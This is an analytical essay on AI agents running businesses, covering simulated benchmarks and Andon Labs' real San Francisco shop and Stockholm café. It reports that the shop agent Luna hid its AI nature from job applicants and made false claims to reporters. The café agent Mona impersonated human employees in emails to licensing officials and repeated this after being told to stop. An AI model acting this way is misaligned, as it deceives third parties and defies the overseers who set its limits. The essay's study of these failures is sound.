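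They compared five models with a computer program that follows fixed rules. The program forecasts demand from the past 30 days, restocks each machine weekly, drops products that sell badly and tries out small price changes. It finished with 210,970 yuan, while GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,350. The other four models, which included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3, also made a profit, but their averages ranged from 91,520 to 148,430 yuan and they finished below the program in every run. These results date from October 2026. The test didn't include Anthropic's larger Opus models or any Google models, so it may understate what the best agents could do.

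The losing agents were often good at part of the job. Claude Sonnet 5.5 set the best prices for the goods on its shelves and wasted the least stock, but its machines were empty on a quarter of all machine-days, often while the right products were in the warehouse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash kept its machines full but paid for too many visits. It spent 35 yuan on one visit to add just four items to a campus machine that had earned only about 5 yuan of gross profit since the previous visit. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that had not sold for weeks, with 2,158 already in the warehouse. With 20 machines, a sensible rule for prices or stock levels can lose money if it ignores what it costs to carry out.

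The agents did not clearly improve with experience either. In 13 of the 15 runs, daily growth was slower near the end than near the beginning. The seasons and the stock had changed by then, so this does not prove that the agents failed to learn, but some repeated their mistakes. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out more units than the warehouse held, corrected itself, and made the same request five days later.

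*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of growth, from one shop to several. The agent had 100,000 yuan and a year on a simulated Chinese online marketplace, where it could run up to four stores at once. It had to find products, bargain with suppliers, ship orders, accept returns and keep enough cash to pay its daily costs. Promotions, natural disasters and supply problems changed demand during the year, and about a quarter of the 576 suppliers turned fraudulent.

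The designers tried to close the loophole that lets an agent talk a supplier into anything. Fixed rules decide what price each supplier will accept, and a language model only puts the decision into words. The agent's time is also limited to a 600-minute working day, and a message to suppliers takes 30 minutes, whether it goes to one firm or ten.

In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol came first among 18 models, with an average of 1,431,425 yuan, about 14 times its starting money, although it ranked only 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, but ranked in the middle for profit. Four models went bankrupt in some runs. The agents often bought the same item again from the same honest supplier, but 16 of the 18 showed no clear sign of getting a better price as the year went on.

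Most of the researchers belong to Alibaba's Qwen team, which also entered its own model, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview. The model earned 416,252 yuan, the most of any with downloadable weights, and the team rated it the best of all the models at improving over the year. That result deserves some caution until somebody else repeats it. The team has less reason to favour OpenAI's model, which earned more than three times as much.

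### Staff, contracts and hostile clients

Shops like these have no employees to manage. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, April 2026) puts an agent in charge of a start-up with eight employees and $200,000 for a simulated year. The firm earns money by accepting contracts for four kinds of AI work, such as training models or preparing data. Each contract has a reward, a quantity of work and a deadline, and the firm pays a penalty of 35% of the reward if it finishes late. The agent decides which contracts to take and which employees work on them, but it cannot hire or fire anyone.

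Margins are tight at the start. At the midpoints of the published settings, wages are about $47,000 a month and an average contract pays a little over $6,000, so the firm needs seven or eight contracts a month to break even, which is about as many as eight people can finish. Wages then rise with each completed contract. To make a real profit, the agent has to build up its reputation, which unlocks better-paid work, and the trust of particular clients, which can halve the work a contract requires. Serving one client slightly reduces the trust of the others, so the agent does better to concentrate on a few.

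About a third of the clients are hostile. They offer attractive rewards, but once the agent accepts, the amount of work at least triples and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. The agent can identify these clients only from a pattern of failed contracts. It sees only its last 20 turns and whatever it has written in a notepad, so if it does not write down a bad client's name, it is likely to accept another contract from that client.

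He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each. Only three consistently ended with more than their starting $200,000. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million, the Chinese model GLM-5 $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 just over $1 million. Two others made a profit on average, and seven lost money. GLM-5 cost under $8 a run, against $86 for Opus 4.6, so token costs need not decide whether such a firm is viable. The scores reflect the state of the art in April 2026, and all of these models have since been superseded.

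Notes were the strongest predictor of success. Opus 4.6 rewrote its notepad about 34 times a run and had usually named the hostile clients by turn 25, but in one run it accepted a contract from a client on its own blacklist. Two-thirds of all runs had no blacklist, and failure to detect hostile clients accounted for 47% of the bankruptcies.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed by taking on too many contracts at once, which He and colleagues call over-parallelization. Employees assigned to several contracts divide their time between them. The whole staff could finish an average contract in just under three working days, but they would need about 20 working days to finish seven at once, and the deadline for a contract of that size is seven days. Sonnet had an average of 7.2 contracts open, and at one point it had 16. It had written itself a rule to take one task at a time, but it accepted four on the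 next turn.

The instructions were partly to blame, because they told every agent to run several tasks at once "when possible". Sonnet's judgment was still poor, since the instructions also explained that this would slow the staff down, and most other models kept to one or two contracts. But the rule in its notepad contradicted its instructions, and a human manager whose boss kept asking for more projects might have made a similar mistake.

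### Five hundred days of noisy data

In *YC-Bench* the agent can look up exactly how fast each employee works. Real managers seldom have such precise information. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a subscription-software company and hides its most important facts from the agent. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and tries to have as much cash as possible after 500 days. If its cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

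The agent works by writing computer code. It can use 34 tools to set prices, buy advertising, fund research, expand server capacity or negotiate with large customers, and it can search a company database of 19 tables. Customers belong to 26 groups with different tastes. A customer subscribes if the quality they perceive is at least the minimum they will accept at the current price. The agent can't see either value, so it has to estimate both from cancellations, support tickets and complaints on simulated social media.

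The agent also spends money long before it sees the benefits. It pays for advertising immediately but collects subscription revenue over the following months, and research may take weeks to improve the product. Meanwhile, a competitor raises customers' expectations by 20% to 50% of any improvement the agent makes, so if the product gets ten points better, customers may soon demand two to five points more. Improvements aimed at one customer group are harder to copy, so the agent gains by finding out which groups are worth serving.

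Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. The study dates from June 2026, and its results run up to GPT-5.6 Sol. They rank each model by its best run:

| Model | Cash after its best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| The other 13 models | $0 to $365,000 | 0 to 3 |

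Ranking by the best run makes the results look better than they usually were. More than half of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy, and GPT-5.6 Sol's two other companies failed around day 190. A balance partway through a run can also be misleading. GPT-5.5 had $6.6 million at one point in one run, but its best complete run ended with $33,000.

The best agents planned in some detail. Claude Fable 5 wrote programs that forecast its cash under several assumptions about how many customers would leave, and kept revising its strategy until late in the run. It spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular customer groups, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt every time. Claude Opus 4.8 used payment records to estimate which customers were likely to stay.

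However, two of the three leaders scored well despite losing all their customers, because the score counts only cash. Opus 4.8 built up a large customer base and then lost all of it midway through its best run, while GPT-5.6 Sol let its customers dwindle to none by day 420. Of the three, only Fable 5 still had a working business at the end.

A program with fixed rules beat every agent. It kept prices constant, concentrated on a few customer groups and adjusted server capacity to recent use, and it ended with $15.8 million. The comparison is not quite fair, because Chen and colleagues tried many versions of the program in the simulator and reported the best, while each agent had to learn the market as it went. Still, a simple, steady policy was available, and no agent found one as good. The theoretical maximum is roughly estimated at $2.2 billion.

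### Do scores fall as the business becomes more complex?

The headline results suggest no simple pattern. The table below divides each top score by the money the agent started with.

| Simulation | Date of scores | Length | Top score | Multiple of starting money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | September 2026 | 1 year | $15,515 | 31 |
| AutoVend | October 2026 | 180 days | 309,350 yuan | 8 |
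| E-Commerce Bench | August 2026 | 1 year | 1,431,425 yuan | 14 |
| YC-Bench | April 2026 | 1 year | $1.27 million | 6 |
| CEO-Bench | June 2026 | 500 days | $12.6 million (best run) | 13 |

The single machine has the highest multiple, but that means little because the starting balances differ. If GPT-6 Astra had made the same profit from a starting balance of $5,000, its multiple would be 4 instead of 31. The simulations also differ in length, in the age of the models tested, and in their prices and costs. CEO-Bench's figure is the best of three runs, while the others are averages.

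A model's vending machine score is a poor guide to how well it will run a simulated company, let alone a real one. On Vending-Bench 2, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $9,619 plus or minus $1,338, which suggests fairly steady results, but in CEO-Bench's simulated start-up it made $11.3 million once and went bankrupt twice. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol with the vending machine, at $10,937, but its best start-up ended with only $71,000, about 1/160 of GPT-5.6 Sol's best result. Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 with the vending machine and much better with the start-up.

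The cleanest test of complexity is to change one feature of a business and keep the rest the same, which Chen and colleagues did with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Weakening the competitor generally left the agent with more cash, and removing the competitor made the task much easier. When they shortened the simulation from 500 days to 50, all the agents they tried still finished below $1 million. This result is harder to interpret because a shorter run leaves less time for investments to pay off, but it suggests that length was not the only difficulty.

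The results are evidence that complexity makes agents less reliable. They are weaker evidence that it lowers the best result an agent can reach, because GPT-6.1 Sol beat the fixed rules with 20 machines and the top models made millions in CEO-Bench. Since a real company does not get three attempts, the bankruptcies matter more to its owner than the best run.

There are few comparisons with people. The original Vending-Bench had one human player, and the $63,000 figure for its successor is an estimate. In *Mini Amusement Parks*, a theme-park simulation from November 2025, people did several times better than the agents. Those agents are now a year old, and Vending-Bench scores have risen so much since then that the gap may well have narrowed.

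### What a simulator leaves out

The main objection to all this evidence is that a simulator contains only the surprises its designers put in. In Vending-Bench, an equation determines how much customers buy as the price changes. None of them asks for a tungsten cube, forges a letter from the board or claims that Apple's staff have voted, which are the things that caused trouble in the real shops. A model could score very high in the simulation and still let a real customer persuade it to give away its stock.

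The simulations also leave out whole functions of a company. The agent in *YC-Bench* cannot hire or dismiss anyone. Chen and colleagues left out legal compliance, security and fundraising to keep the runs affordable. They also reduced the product to a single number for quality, because they had found no reliable way to judge an agent's ideas for changing it. A founder might spend most of the first year on these matters.

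Defenders of simulation can reply that it separates planning failures from tool failures. An agent running a real online shop may fail because its business idea is poor, but also because a website blocks automated visitors or a form requires a phone number. In a simulator every tool works, so a broken tool can't explain why Kimi K3 orders more of a product that nobody buys.

This is a good reply as far as failures go, but some failures that look like bad planning may come from the harness. When Chen and colleagues moved Claude Fable 5 from their own simple harness to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it took fewer turns per simulated day and made less money. GPT-5.6 Sol also did worse in OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, than in the simple harness. A simulator can also be harder than real life in some ways. A real chief executive could phone a few customers to ask why they were leaving, but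 the agent in CEO-Bench cannot.

The reply is weaker when applied to successes. A good score shows that an agent can plan, as a real business requires, in a market with fixed rules and working tools. It doesn't show whether the agent can cope with anything else. GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench 2 in September 2026, but its successor sold nothing in the real online businesses that Andon Labs had it run that December.

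## A San Francisco shop with an AI manager and human staff

Andon Market is a small boutique that Andon Labs opened in San Francisco on April 10, 2026, with an AI agent called Luna in charge. It is a closer test than a vending machine of whether an agent can run a company, because Luna also had to deal with rent, walk-in customers and California's employment law. One employee Luna hired was usually late, whereas employees in the simulated companies have fixed skills and turn up every day. The shop's results are harder to interpret than a simulator score, partly because people at Andon kept stepping in.

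### What Luna decided by itself

Andon's founders signed a three-year lease for a shop on an expensive shopping street, at $7,500 a month. They put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a payment card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes the first weeks. Blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes Andon's statement that Luna could "do whatever it wanted" with the space.

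Luna decided to sell books, candles, prints, games and snacks, and designed a smiley-face logo for the shop. It set the prices and opening hours, dealt with suppliers, found painters and commissioned a mural. It also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired three people, without health benefits. It paid one man $24 an hour and two women $22, explaining that the man had more experience.

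The staff open the shop, fill the shelves and watch for thieves, while Luna sends them instructions over Slack. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reported that Luna used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for written work and a cheaper Google model for speech. The shop had no price tags, so customers had to pick up a telephone receiver and ask Luna what things cost. The founders arranged this so that people would talk to Luna, which may suit an experiment but is unusual for a shop.

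In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna also said that it sought approval for large purchases, new opening hours and policy changes from people at Andon, whom it called its board. It said that one of them had asked why it kept reordering bottled water, and that it then cancelled the order. Luna's statements about itself are unreliable, but if this account is roughly right, the shop needed human approval for some decisions within weeks of opening and so never ran with full autonomy.

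Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay, so that no one's livelihood depends on "an AI's judgment alone". Stan argues that this arrangement is what keeps the workers safe. It also makes Luna's job easier than an ordinary shopkeeper's, because an established company with other income bears the consequences of any mistake Luna makes with people.

### Too many candles and too few staff

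Luna's buying mistakes resembled those of the office vending shop. It kept ordering candles. It bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Some of its branded goods came back from the printer with only a circle where the smiley face should have been. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that Luna also bought $700 worth of prints of its own art and reordered products that did not sell.

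Scheduling mistakes did more damage. Luna left the shop without staff on one of its first two days (opening day according to SFist (2026), the day after according to Claw Times) and had to email employees to ask whether anyone could come in. Later in April, its muddled staff schedule closed the shop for three days. The shop sold nothing on those days, which accounted for about $750 of its $7,500 monthly rent. A staffing mistake can stop all of a shop's sales, whereas a vending machine with one badly chosen snack can still sell the others.

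Luna also tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. The OECD, which keeps a database of AI incidents, attributes this to a system error (*AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions*, 2026). The mistake seems to have done little harm, since Luna still found painters and opened the shop on time.

### False statements and a security camera

Luna told one reporter that the shop sold tea, which it did not, and claimed to have signed the lease. Some weeks later it quoted Sherwood News the shop's profit margin on tea, though the shop may have stocked some by then. It also promised to call the Sherwood reporter back, although it could not make outgoing calls. When the reporter brought this up, Luna said it had failed to brief its voice agent properly.

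Some of these errors may come from the harness. The speech model was faster and cheaper than the main one but more easily confused, and Andon could presumably have paid for a better one. But the harness doesn't excuse Luna's conduct towards job applicants. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna chose not to tell candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them. Applicants would want to know that before deciding whether to take the job.

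Luna could view still images from the shop's security camera. After it saw an employee using a phone during a quiet hour, it added stricter phone rules to the staff handbook. Petersson said "it feels dystopian", according to Claw Times, which cited NBC News.

In most other respects Luna was a lenient manager. It answered "no worries" when staff were late, gave them days off even when that meant closing the shop, and offered to lend an employee money. It also approved a seven-day run of shifts, which may have broken California's rules on working hours. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising The Decoder's coverage, reports that Luna and the agent running Andon's Stockholm café approved all 26 requests for time off and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals.

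The strict phone rule seems inconsistent with this leniency. One possible explanation is that Luna could see the whole problem in a single picture of somebody on the phone, while noticing a habit of lateness requires comparing several shifts.

### Where the money went

By the time of the New York Times report, Luna had lost $13,000 since opening. It told the television station behind KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that it could turn a profit in three months, which the founders thought unlikely. They were right. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reported in August that the balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,200. (The Hustle gives the loss as $62,000, probably by mistaking the money left for the money lost.)

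Petersson blamed the losses on Luna's lenient management and poor business sense, but that can only be part of the explanation. Four months' rent is $30,000, more than three-quarters of the $38,800 that had gone, and being stricter with staff would not have reduced it. A tungsten cube that cost Luna $162 and sells for $225 makes a gross profit of $63, so the shop would have to sell about 119 cubes a month to cover the rent alone. Luna told Sherwood News that it aimed for an average margin in the mid-30s percent. At 35%, the shop would need sales of about $32,000 a month to cover rent and one full-time worker on $22 an hour.

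The shop probably did not come close to that. In April, iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF* described few customers and two employees with little to do.

The published balance may also understate the loss. If Luna's account paid the rent, the other $8,800 of the fall is what the shop spent on painters, stock and wages, minus what it earned. A single full-time worker would have cost about $15,000 over those four months. So either sales were better than visitors' impressions suggest, or Andon paid some of the bills from another account. None of these reports gives total sales or token costs, so it is impossible to say how far the business was from breaking even.

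Petersson told NBC News that Luna had one advantage over the earlier vending machine agents, which kept buying without keeping track of how close they were to bankruptcy. Luna tracked its money better, but the bigger problem was that it could not earn enough to cover a rent it had not agreed to.

### How an AI came to dismiss a worker

On August 14, Andon announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee, the first such decision by an AI boss as far as the company knew. By then the shop seems to have moved to a newer model. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), a reprint from the business magazine Inc., names Claude Opus 4.8, as does TechFeed, though Stan still gives Sonnet 4.6. Put together, the reports give this sequence:

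1. Six days before hiring the worker, Luna wrote a staff handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal.
2. The worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts, once by 68 minutes when nobody else was there to open up. Luna recorded six of the 17 and let the other 11 pass.
3. Other trouble followed. Luna approved a trip to buy snacks on the company card and then changed its mind, but the worker bought them anyway. Another time it wrote "STOP" to keep the worker from leaving the shop unattended.
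4. People at Andon told Luna to search its memory for the handbook and consider whether the worker was a good fit.
5. Luna found the rules but recommended only a warning.
6. Somebody at Andon pointed out that the worker had already had several formal talks and a written warning.
7. Luna went through the whole record and recommended dismissal. As an alternative, it suggested a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan.
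8. People at Andon reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised that it was best done in a conversation, which meant that a person had to do it.

The reports differ on how much Luna had done before Andon stepped in. Stan describes months of escalating warnings and extra training. That is hard to reconcile with the 27 late arrivals that drew no warning, unless the warnings came later. Either way, Luna had lost track of them by the time it made its first recommendation.

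If the worker's late arrivals had been evenly spread, the third would have come by about the fifth shift. Even the six that Luna recorded were twice the number needed for a formal warning, if they fell close enough together. Luna had a rule and at least some of the evidence, but it did not connect the two until somebody asked.

Andon says the handbook "disappeared" from Luna's memory, but Luna found it again once it looked, so the text must still have been stored somewhere and Luna had failed to retrieve it. More storage would not fix that, but a simple program that counted late arrivals and sent Luna the relevant rule after the third one probably would. The forced price checks in Anthropic's office shop worked in much the same way. However, someone has to foresee a problem to write such a program, and lateness is easy to foresee.

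### Who made the decision

Andon acknowledged that Luna had needed a nudge, but "nudge" seems too weak a word. People at Andon noticed the problem, decided when to raise it, corrected Luna's first answer and had the final say. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, felt that they had led Luna to its decision. Their question, whether somebody was "really the right fit", was a leading one, since a human manager could guess from it what their employers thought.

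There is some evidence that the models partly used their own judgment about the facts and that the question did not determine their answers. When Andon replayed the case with seven models, three times each, four recommended dismissal every time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. In a later test, the much older GPT-4o, which is known for flattering users, chose dismissal in only 20% of runs. The replays provide much less evidence about whether any of the models would have noticed the lateness unprompted, which Luna failed to do.

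I would put little weight on the label "first firing by an AI" for that reason.

By the definition of full autonomy used here, Luna made a recommendation that needed human approval. Ynetnews reports that Andon's managers intervene only when the AI does something illegal or unethical. Tolerating lateness is neither, so the managers went beyond that rule in this case.

Luna then had to find a replacement, and it was no stricter than before. Its preferred candidate had missed the first interview and changed jobs often. In all 21 replays, the models also recommended hiring this person and treated the job changes as a sign of broad experience. When Andon reminded the models how the previous employee had behaved, they recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 replays. Luna could not reach any referees, but it gave the candidate a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring them, as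 did the models in 17 of the replays. Andon finally insisted on at least one reference, and the candidate did not get the job.

Petersson worries instead that AI managers could be too harsh. He told Inc. that developers are training models to be "more ruthless and follow goals", and that people may not want to live in a world where such models can fire them. The replays slightly support this worry, since the more capable models chose dismissal more consistently. But Petersson also said that a human manager would have acted much earlier, so dismissal in this case is hardly ruthless. A worker who was late because of a sick child would make a better test.

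### What the staff thought

One part-time employee, who had been there since the opening, told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and that his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal did not bother him, because he had found his former colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He was more concerned that Luna was not running the shop profitably. Felix Johnson, the employee on $24 an hour, told the New York Times that Luna checked in often and had a kind tone, but that its choice of stock was "very all over the place". Ynetnews quotes less happy workers, who called having an algorithm for a boss "nauseating" and "disgusting".

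If the supervisor plays almost no part in the staff's work, the people in the shop must be settling many small matters themselves, such as what to tell a confused customer. These decisions, which nobody has counted, make it hard to know how much of the shop's daily running to credit to Luna, even on days when no one from Andon intervened.

### Publicity stunt or experiment?

Barmann sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon, but admits that it may foreshadow what happens at real businesses. The criticism is partly fair, since Andon's business benefits from the attention. Some customers come only because an AI is in charge, and the lack of price tags encourages them to talk to it.

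The founders reply that they wanted to see what happens when an AI manages people before the practice becomes widespread. They have no plans for a chain, according to The Hustle, and want to learn "how much autonomy AI can responsibly hold". Luna gives its own answer in *On Running a Real Business*, written 13 days after the opening, conceding that novelty brings people in only once and will not sustain a three-year lease.

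The company reported the forgotten handbook and the 11 unrecorded late arrivals, which it would not have done if it only wanted to advertise AI managers. But it sells safety tests and can also profit from an embarrassing story, so its candour does not rule out a publicity motive.

The trial is a poor test of profitability because the founders chose a high rent, did not expect to make money, and had no similar shop under a human manager for comparison. It works much better as a way to find failures, because a forgotten rule or an unstaffed shift is a failure whatever the rent.

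Andon writes in its Y Combinator profile that "safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". The company may mean that people cannot watch every decision once agents run many businesses, which is a reasonable worry. In its own shop, however, people noticed the lateness, supplied the missing history and stopped a doubtful hire. If they had left Luna alone, the shop would probably still employ the worker who came late.

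## A Stockholm café with an AI manager

Eight days after Luna's shop opened in San Francisco, Andon Labs opened a café in Vasastan, a residential district of Stockholm. The company signed the lease and handed it, with some starting capital, to Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. Andon wanted to repeat the San Francisco experiment far away and "add European bureaucracy", according to a quotation in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*. Brooks (2026), in *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental*, reported for the Associated Press that Mona was given brief instructions to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details by itself and ask for any tools it lacked.

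A café has most of a shop's problems and several of its own. If Luna orders too many candles, they can sit on the shelf for months, but a café has to throw away stale bread. If it orders too little bread, it has no sandwiches to sell. It also needs permission to handle food, serve alcohol and put tables on the pavement, and it has to respect its staff's working hours and holidays. Its menu depends on kitchen equipment that the agent cannot see or operate, so somebody has to tell it what the kitchen can do.

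A café's mistakes can also make people ill. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. Andon would probably be legally responsible, but the people best placed to prevent the poisoning are two baristas who take instructions from Mona.

### Permits, contracts and two baristas

Mona did its best work before the café opened. It read the lease and listed urgent tasks, including the food registration, the landlord's approvals and the deadline for a $13,000 deposit, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. It arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers, and obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating.

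Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon's account of how Mona applied for a seating permit through a police website. Mona attached its own sketch, though it had never seen the street. The police sent the application back for revision and eventually approved it. The website did not require BankID, the electronic identity that people in Sweden use to sign in to banks and public services. A person presumably has to sign forms that do require it.

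Paperwork also suits an agent because somebody checks it. An official returns a bad application, and the mistake causes a delay of a few days, but a wholesaler that receives an order for 3,000 gloves just delivers them.

Mona advertised for baristas on LinkedIn and Indeed, disclosing in the first line that it was an AI. Luna had hidden this from some applicants. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), an account of a visit in June, reports that about 30 people applied, some of them with doctorates or jobs in tech. Mona passed over those applicants for people who could make coffee, which seems sensible. One of the people it chose was Kajetan Grzelczak, who had made coffee for four years.

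In *Would you take orders from a chatbot?* (Farrant, 2026), Grzelczak called Mona "surprisingly a good boss". He could add his own dishes to the menu, and he liked the job better than his earlier café jobs. But he also told AFP, in *An experimental cafe run by AI opens in Stockholm* (2026), that Mona sent him messages at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases out of his own pocket.

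The café nevertheless passed a labour inspection, according to Lukas Petersson. Lichtenberg, who reported this, describes Swedish labour authorities as among the most rigorous in Europe. How much credit Mona deserves is unclear. Andon is the legal employer, and Hanna Petersson, a member of its technical staff, told AFP that the company would have stepped in if Mona had set poor wages. Lukas Petersson gave no details of what the inspectors examined, and they may never have seen the messages Mona sent at night.

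### Eggs, tomatoes and bread

In the first week of stocking the café, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones to put in fresh sandwiches. The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf that showed customers these purchases, along with 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and nine litres of coconut milk.

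A list of kitchen equipment in Mona's instructions would probably have prevented the mistake with the eggs. The mistake with the tomatoes is stranger, because any current model could explain why canned tomatoes make a sandwich soggy. As with the onion contract at Anthropic's office, the agent seems to have had the knowledge it needed but failed to use it.

Mona kept getting the bread orders wrong. On some days it ordered far too much, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. In the first two weeks it missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and placed expensive emergency orders with a grocery delivery service. One of these arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on a day off to receive it. In one 48-hour period, Mona sent ten orders to the same supplier of disposable goods and wasted $106 on delivery fees.

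Hanna Petersson's explanation is that Mona "completely forgets" past orders once they drop out of its context window. That would explain duplicate orders, but not the eggs. It is also a poor excuse for missing a bakery's daily deadline, which a calendar reminder would cover. Andon had already given Claudius software to track orders at Anthropic's office, so the café's harness is partly to blame.

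By June, Andon had replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, apparently to compare the two. Grzelczak found the new Mona much stricter. It checked the stock down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. But on the day of the Nextgov/FCW visit, there were no cinnamon buns because Mona had not ordered any, and most of the menu was unavailable. Mona may have gone from ordering too much to ordering too little, though a single visit is weak evidence.

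Staff could not rely on what Mona told them about events either. According to Nextgov/FCW, Mona booked an event for 150 people without telling them. In a later Ukrainian account, Mona told a barista to expect 150 people for an event that nobody had planned.

### Emails in other people's names

Mona's most serious misconduct was writing to officials at the city's alcohol licensing office in the name of an Andon employee, because it reasoned that they would answer a human faster. After Andon told it to stop, Mona did it again using another employee's name.

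Mona may have repeated the behavior because the instruction had dropped out of its context window, as old orders had. Or Mona may have interpreted the ban as covering only the first colleague. In either case, Andon could not rely on a rule it had given Mona in conversation. It would be safer to have the email software mark every message as written by an AI, in a line that Mona could not remove.

Artem Yatsenko, a Ukrainian restaurateur, thinks the model is not to blame for the café's problems because Andon told it to run a café without giving it a proper framework. He is probably right about the problems with the eggs and the gloves, which an equipment list and a spending limit would have prevented. His argument is weaker for the emails, because Andon had set a limit there and Mona broke it.

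Willison objects to the experiment because it takes up the time of people who never agreed to join it. The police had to deal with an invented sketch, and suppliers often got several emails headed "EMERGENCY" when Mona wanted to change an order. He wants a person involved in any outgoing action that affects others. Requiring a person's approval would probably have stopped the false emails. But almost everything a café manager does affects a supplier, an official or an employee, so the person giving approval would be doing much of the managing. Requiring approval only for messages to authorities and unusually large orders would have caught the sketch, the false emails and the gloves with far less work, though it would not have got the bread ordered on time.

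Even without such a gate, Mona did not have full autonomy. Andon monitored wages and corrected Mona's conduct. An Andon employee who lived nearby took care of the till and technical problems, though she rarely came in.

### From "boomed" to fewer than ten purchases a day

In early May, PYMNTS reported in a headline that business had "boomed". On May 12, Landymore (2026) wrote in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the agent was driving the café out of business. The latest figures come from Tuutti (2026), *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, published on November 12.

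| Date | Sales | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| First 14 days, from April 18 | 44,000 kronor (about $4,660) | Not reported |
| May 11 | More than $5,700 since opening | Less than $5,000 of just over $21,000 |
| June | Not reported | 18,486 of 300,000 kronor |
| November | Fewer than ten purchases on most days | Not reported |

The "boom" amounted to about $333 a day in revenue. Two deals Mona negotiated brought in $1,269, more than a quarter of the total if the total includes them. One customer paid $952 for 300 vouchers so he could give away coffee, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. These were clever sales, but the café can't expect to repeat them every fortnight. It also still had to make the 300 coffees, which the customer had bought for about $3.17 each.

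Landymore's gloomier headline has proved more accurate, but his explanation is doubtful. He blamed needless supplies for using up more than three-quarters of the budget, whereas Brooks reported that much of the money went on one-time setup costs. Napkins, gloves and canned tomatoes in those quantities probably cost hundreds of dollars, not $16,000. If Mona paid the $13,000 deposit out of its budget, that alone would explain most of the fall. Landlords normally return deposits, so this would not really be a loss.

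Setup costs may not explain the later fall in the café's funds. The $21,000 budget reported in May was about 200,000 kronor at the exchange rate PYMNTS used, so Andon may have added another 100,000 by June. If so, the café used up as much as 129,000 kronor in about a month, after most of the setup should have been over. If Andon added nothing and the May reports left out part of the starting money, the fall was at most about 29,000 kronor.

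### When the manager costs more than the coffee brings in

By November, Mona's token cost matched or exceeded the café's revenue on many days, even before counting coffee, rent and the baristas' wages.

Running Mona, the café's AI manager, for a day could cost as much as nine purchases bring in. April's sales and customer numbers suggest that each visitor spent roughly 30 to 60 kronor, so nine purchases would bring in about $30 to $60. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) reports that Mona runs about once every 30 minutes, which is 48 times a day if it also runs at night. Suppose that it reads 200,000 tokens each time. At GPT-5.5's price of $5 per million, reading alone would cost $48 a day, before any discount for repeated text. The real number of tokens is not public, but the cost hardly depends on sales, because Mona has to check its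 email and stock whether or not anybody buys a coffee.

Comparing token cost with revenue also makes the agent look more affordable than it is, because a café keeps only a small part of its revenue. If it keeps 10% after paying for food, wages and rent, it needs $480 in sales to cover $48 of tokens. The café did not average that much even in its first two weeks.

A human manager in Stockholm would cost far more than $48 a day, so Mona could be good value in a busy café. But the owner of a very small café can manage it while serving customers, which Mona can't do. Andon could probably reduce the bill by running fewer checks at night or, as GLM-5's results in *YC-Bench* suggest, by using a cheaper model. But with fewer than ten purchases a day, the café would almost certainly lose money even if the tokens were free.

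### How much of the loss is Mona's fault?

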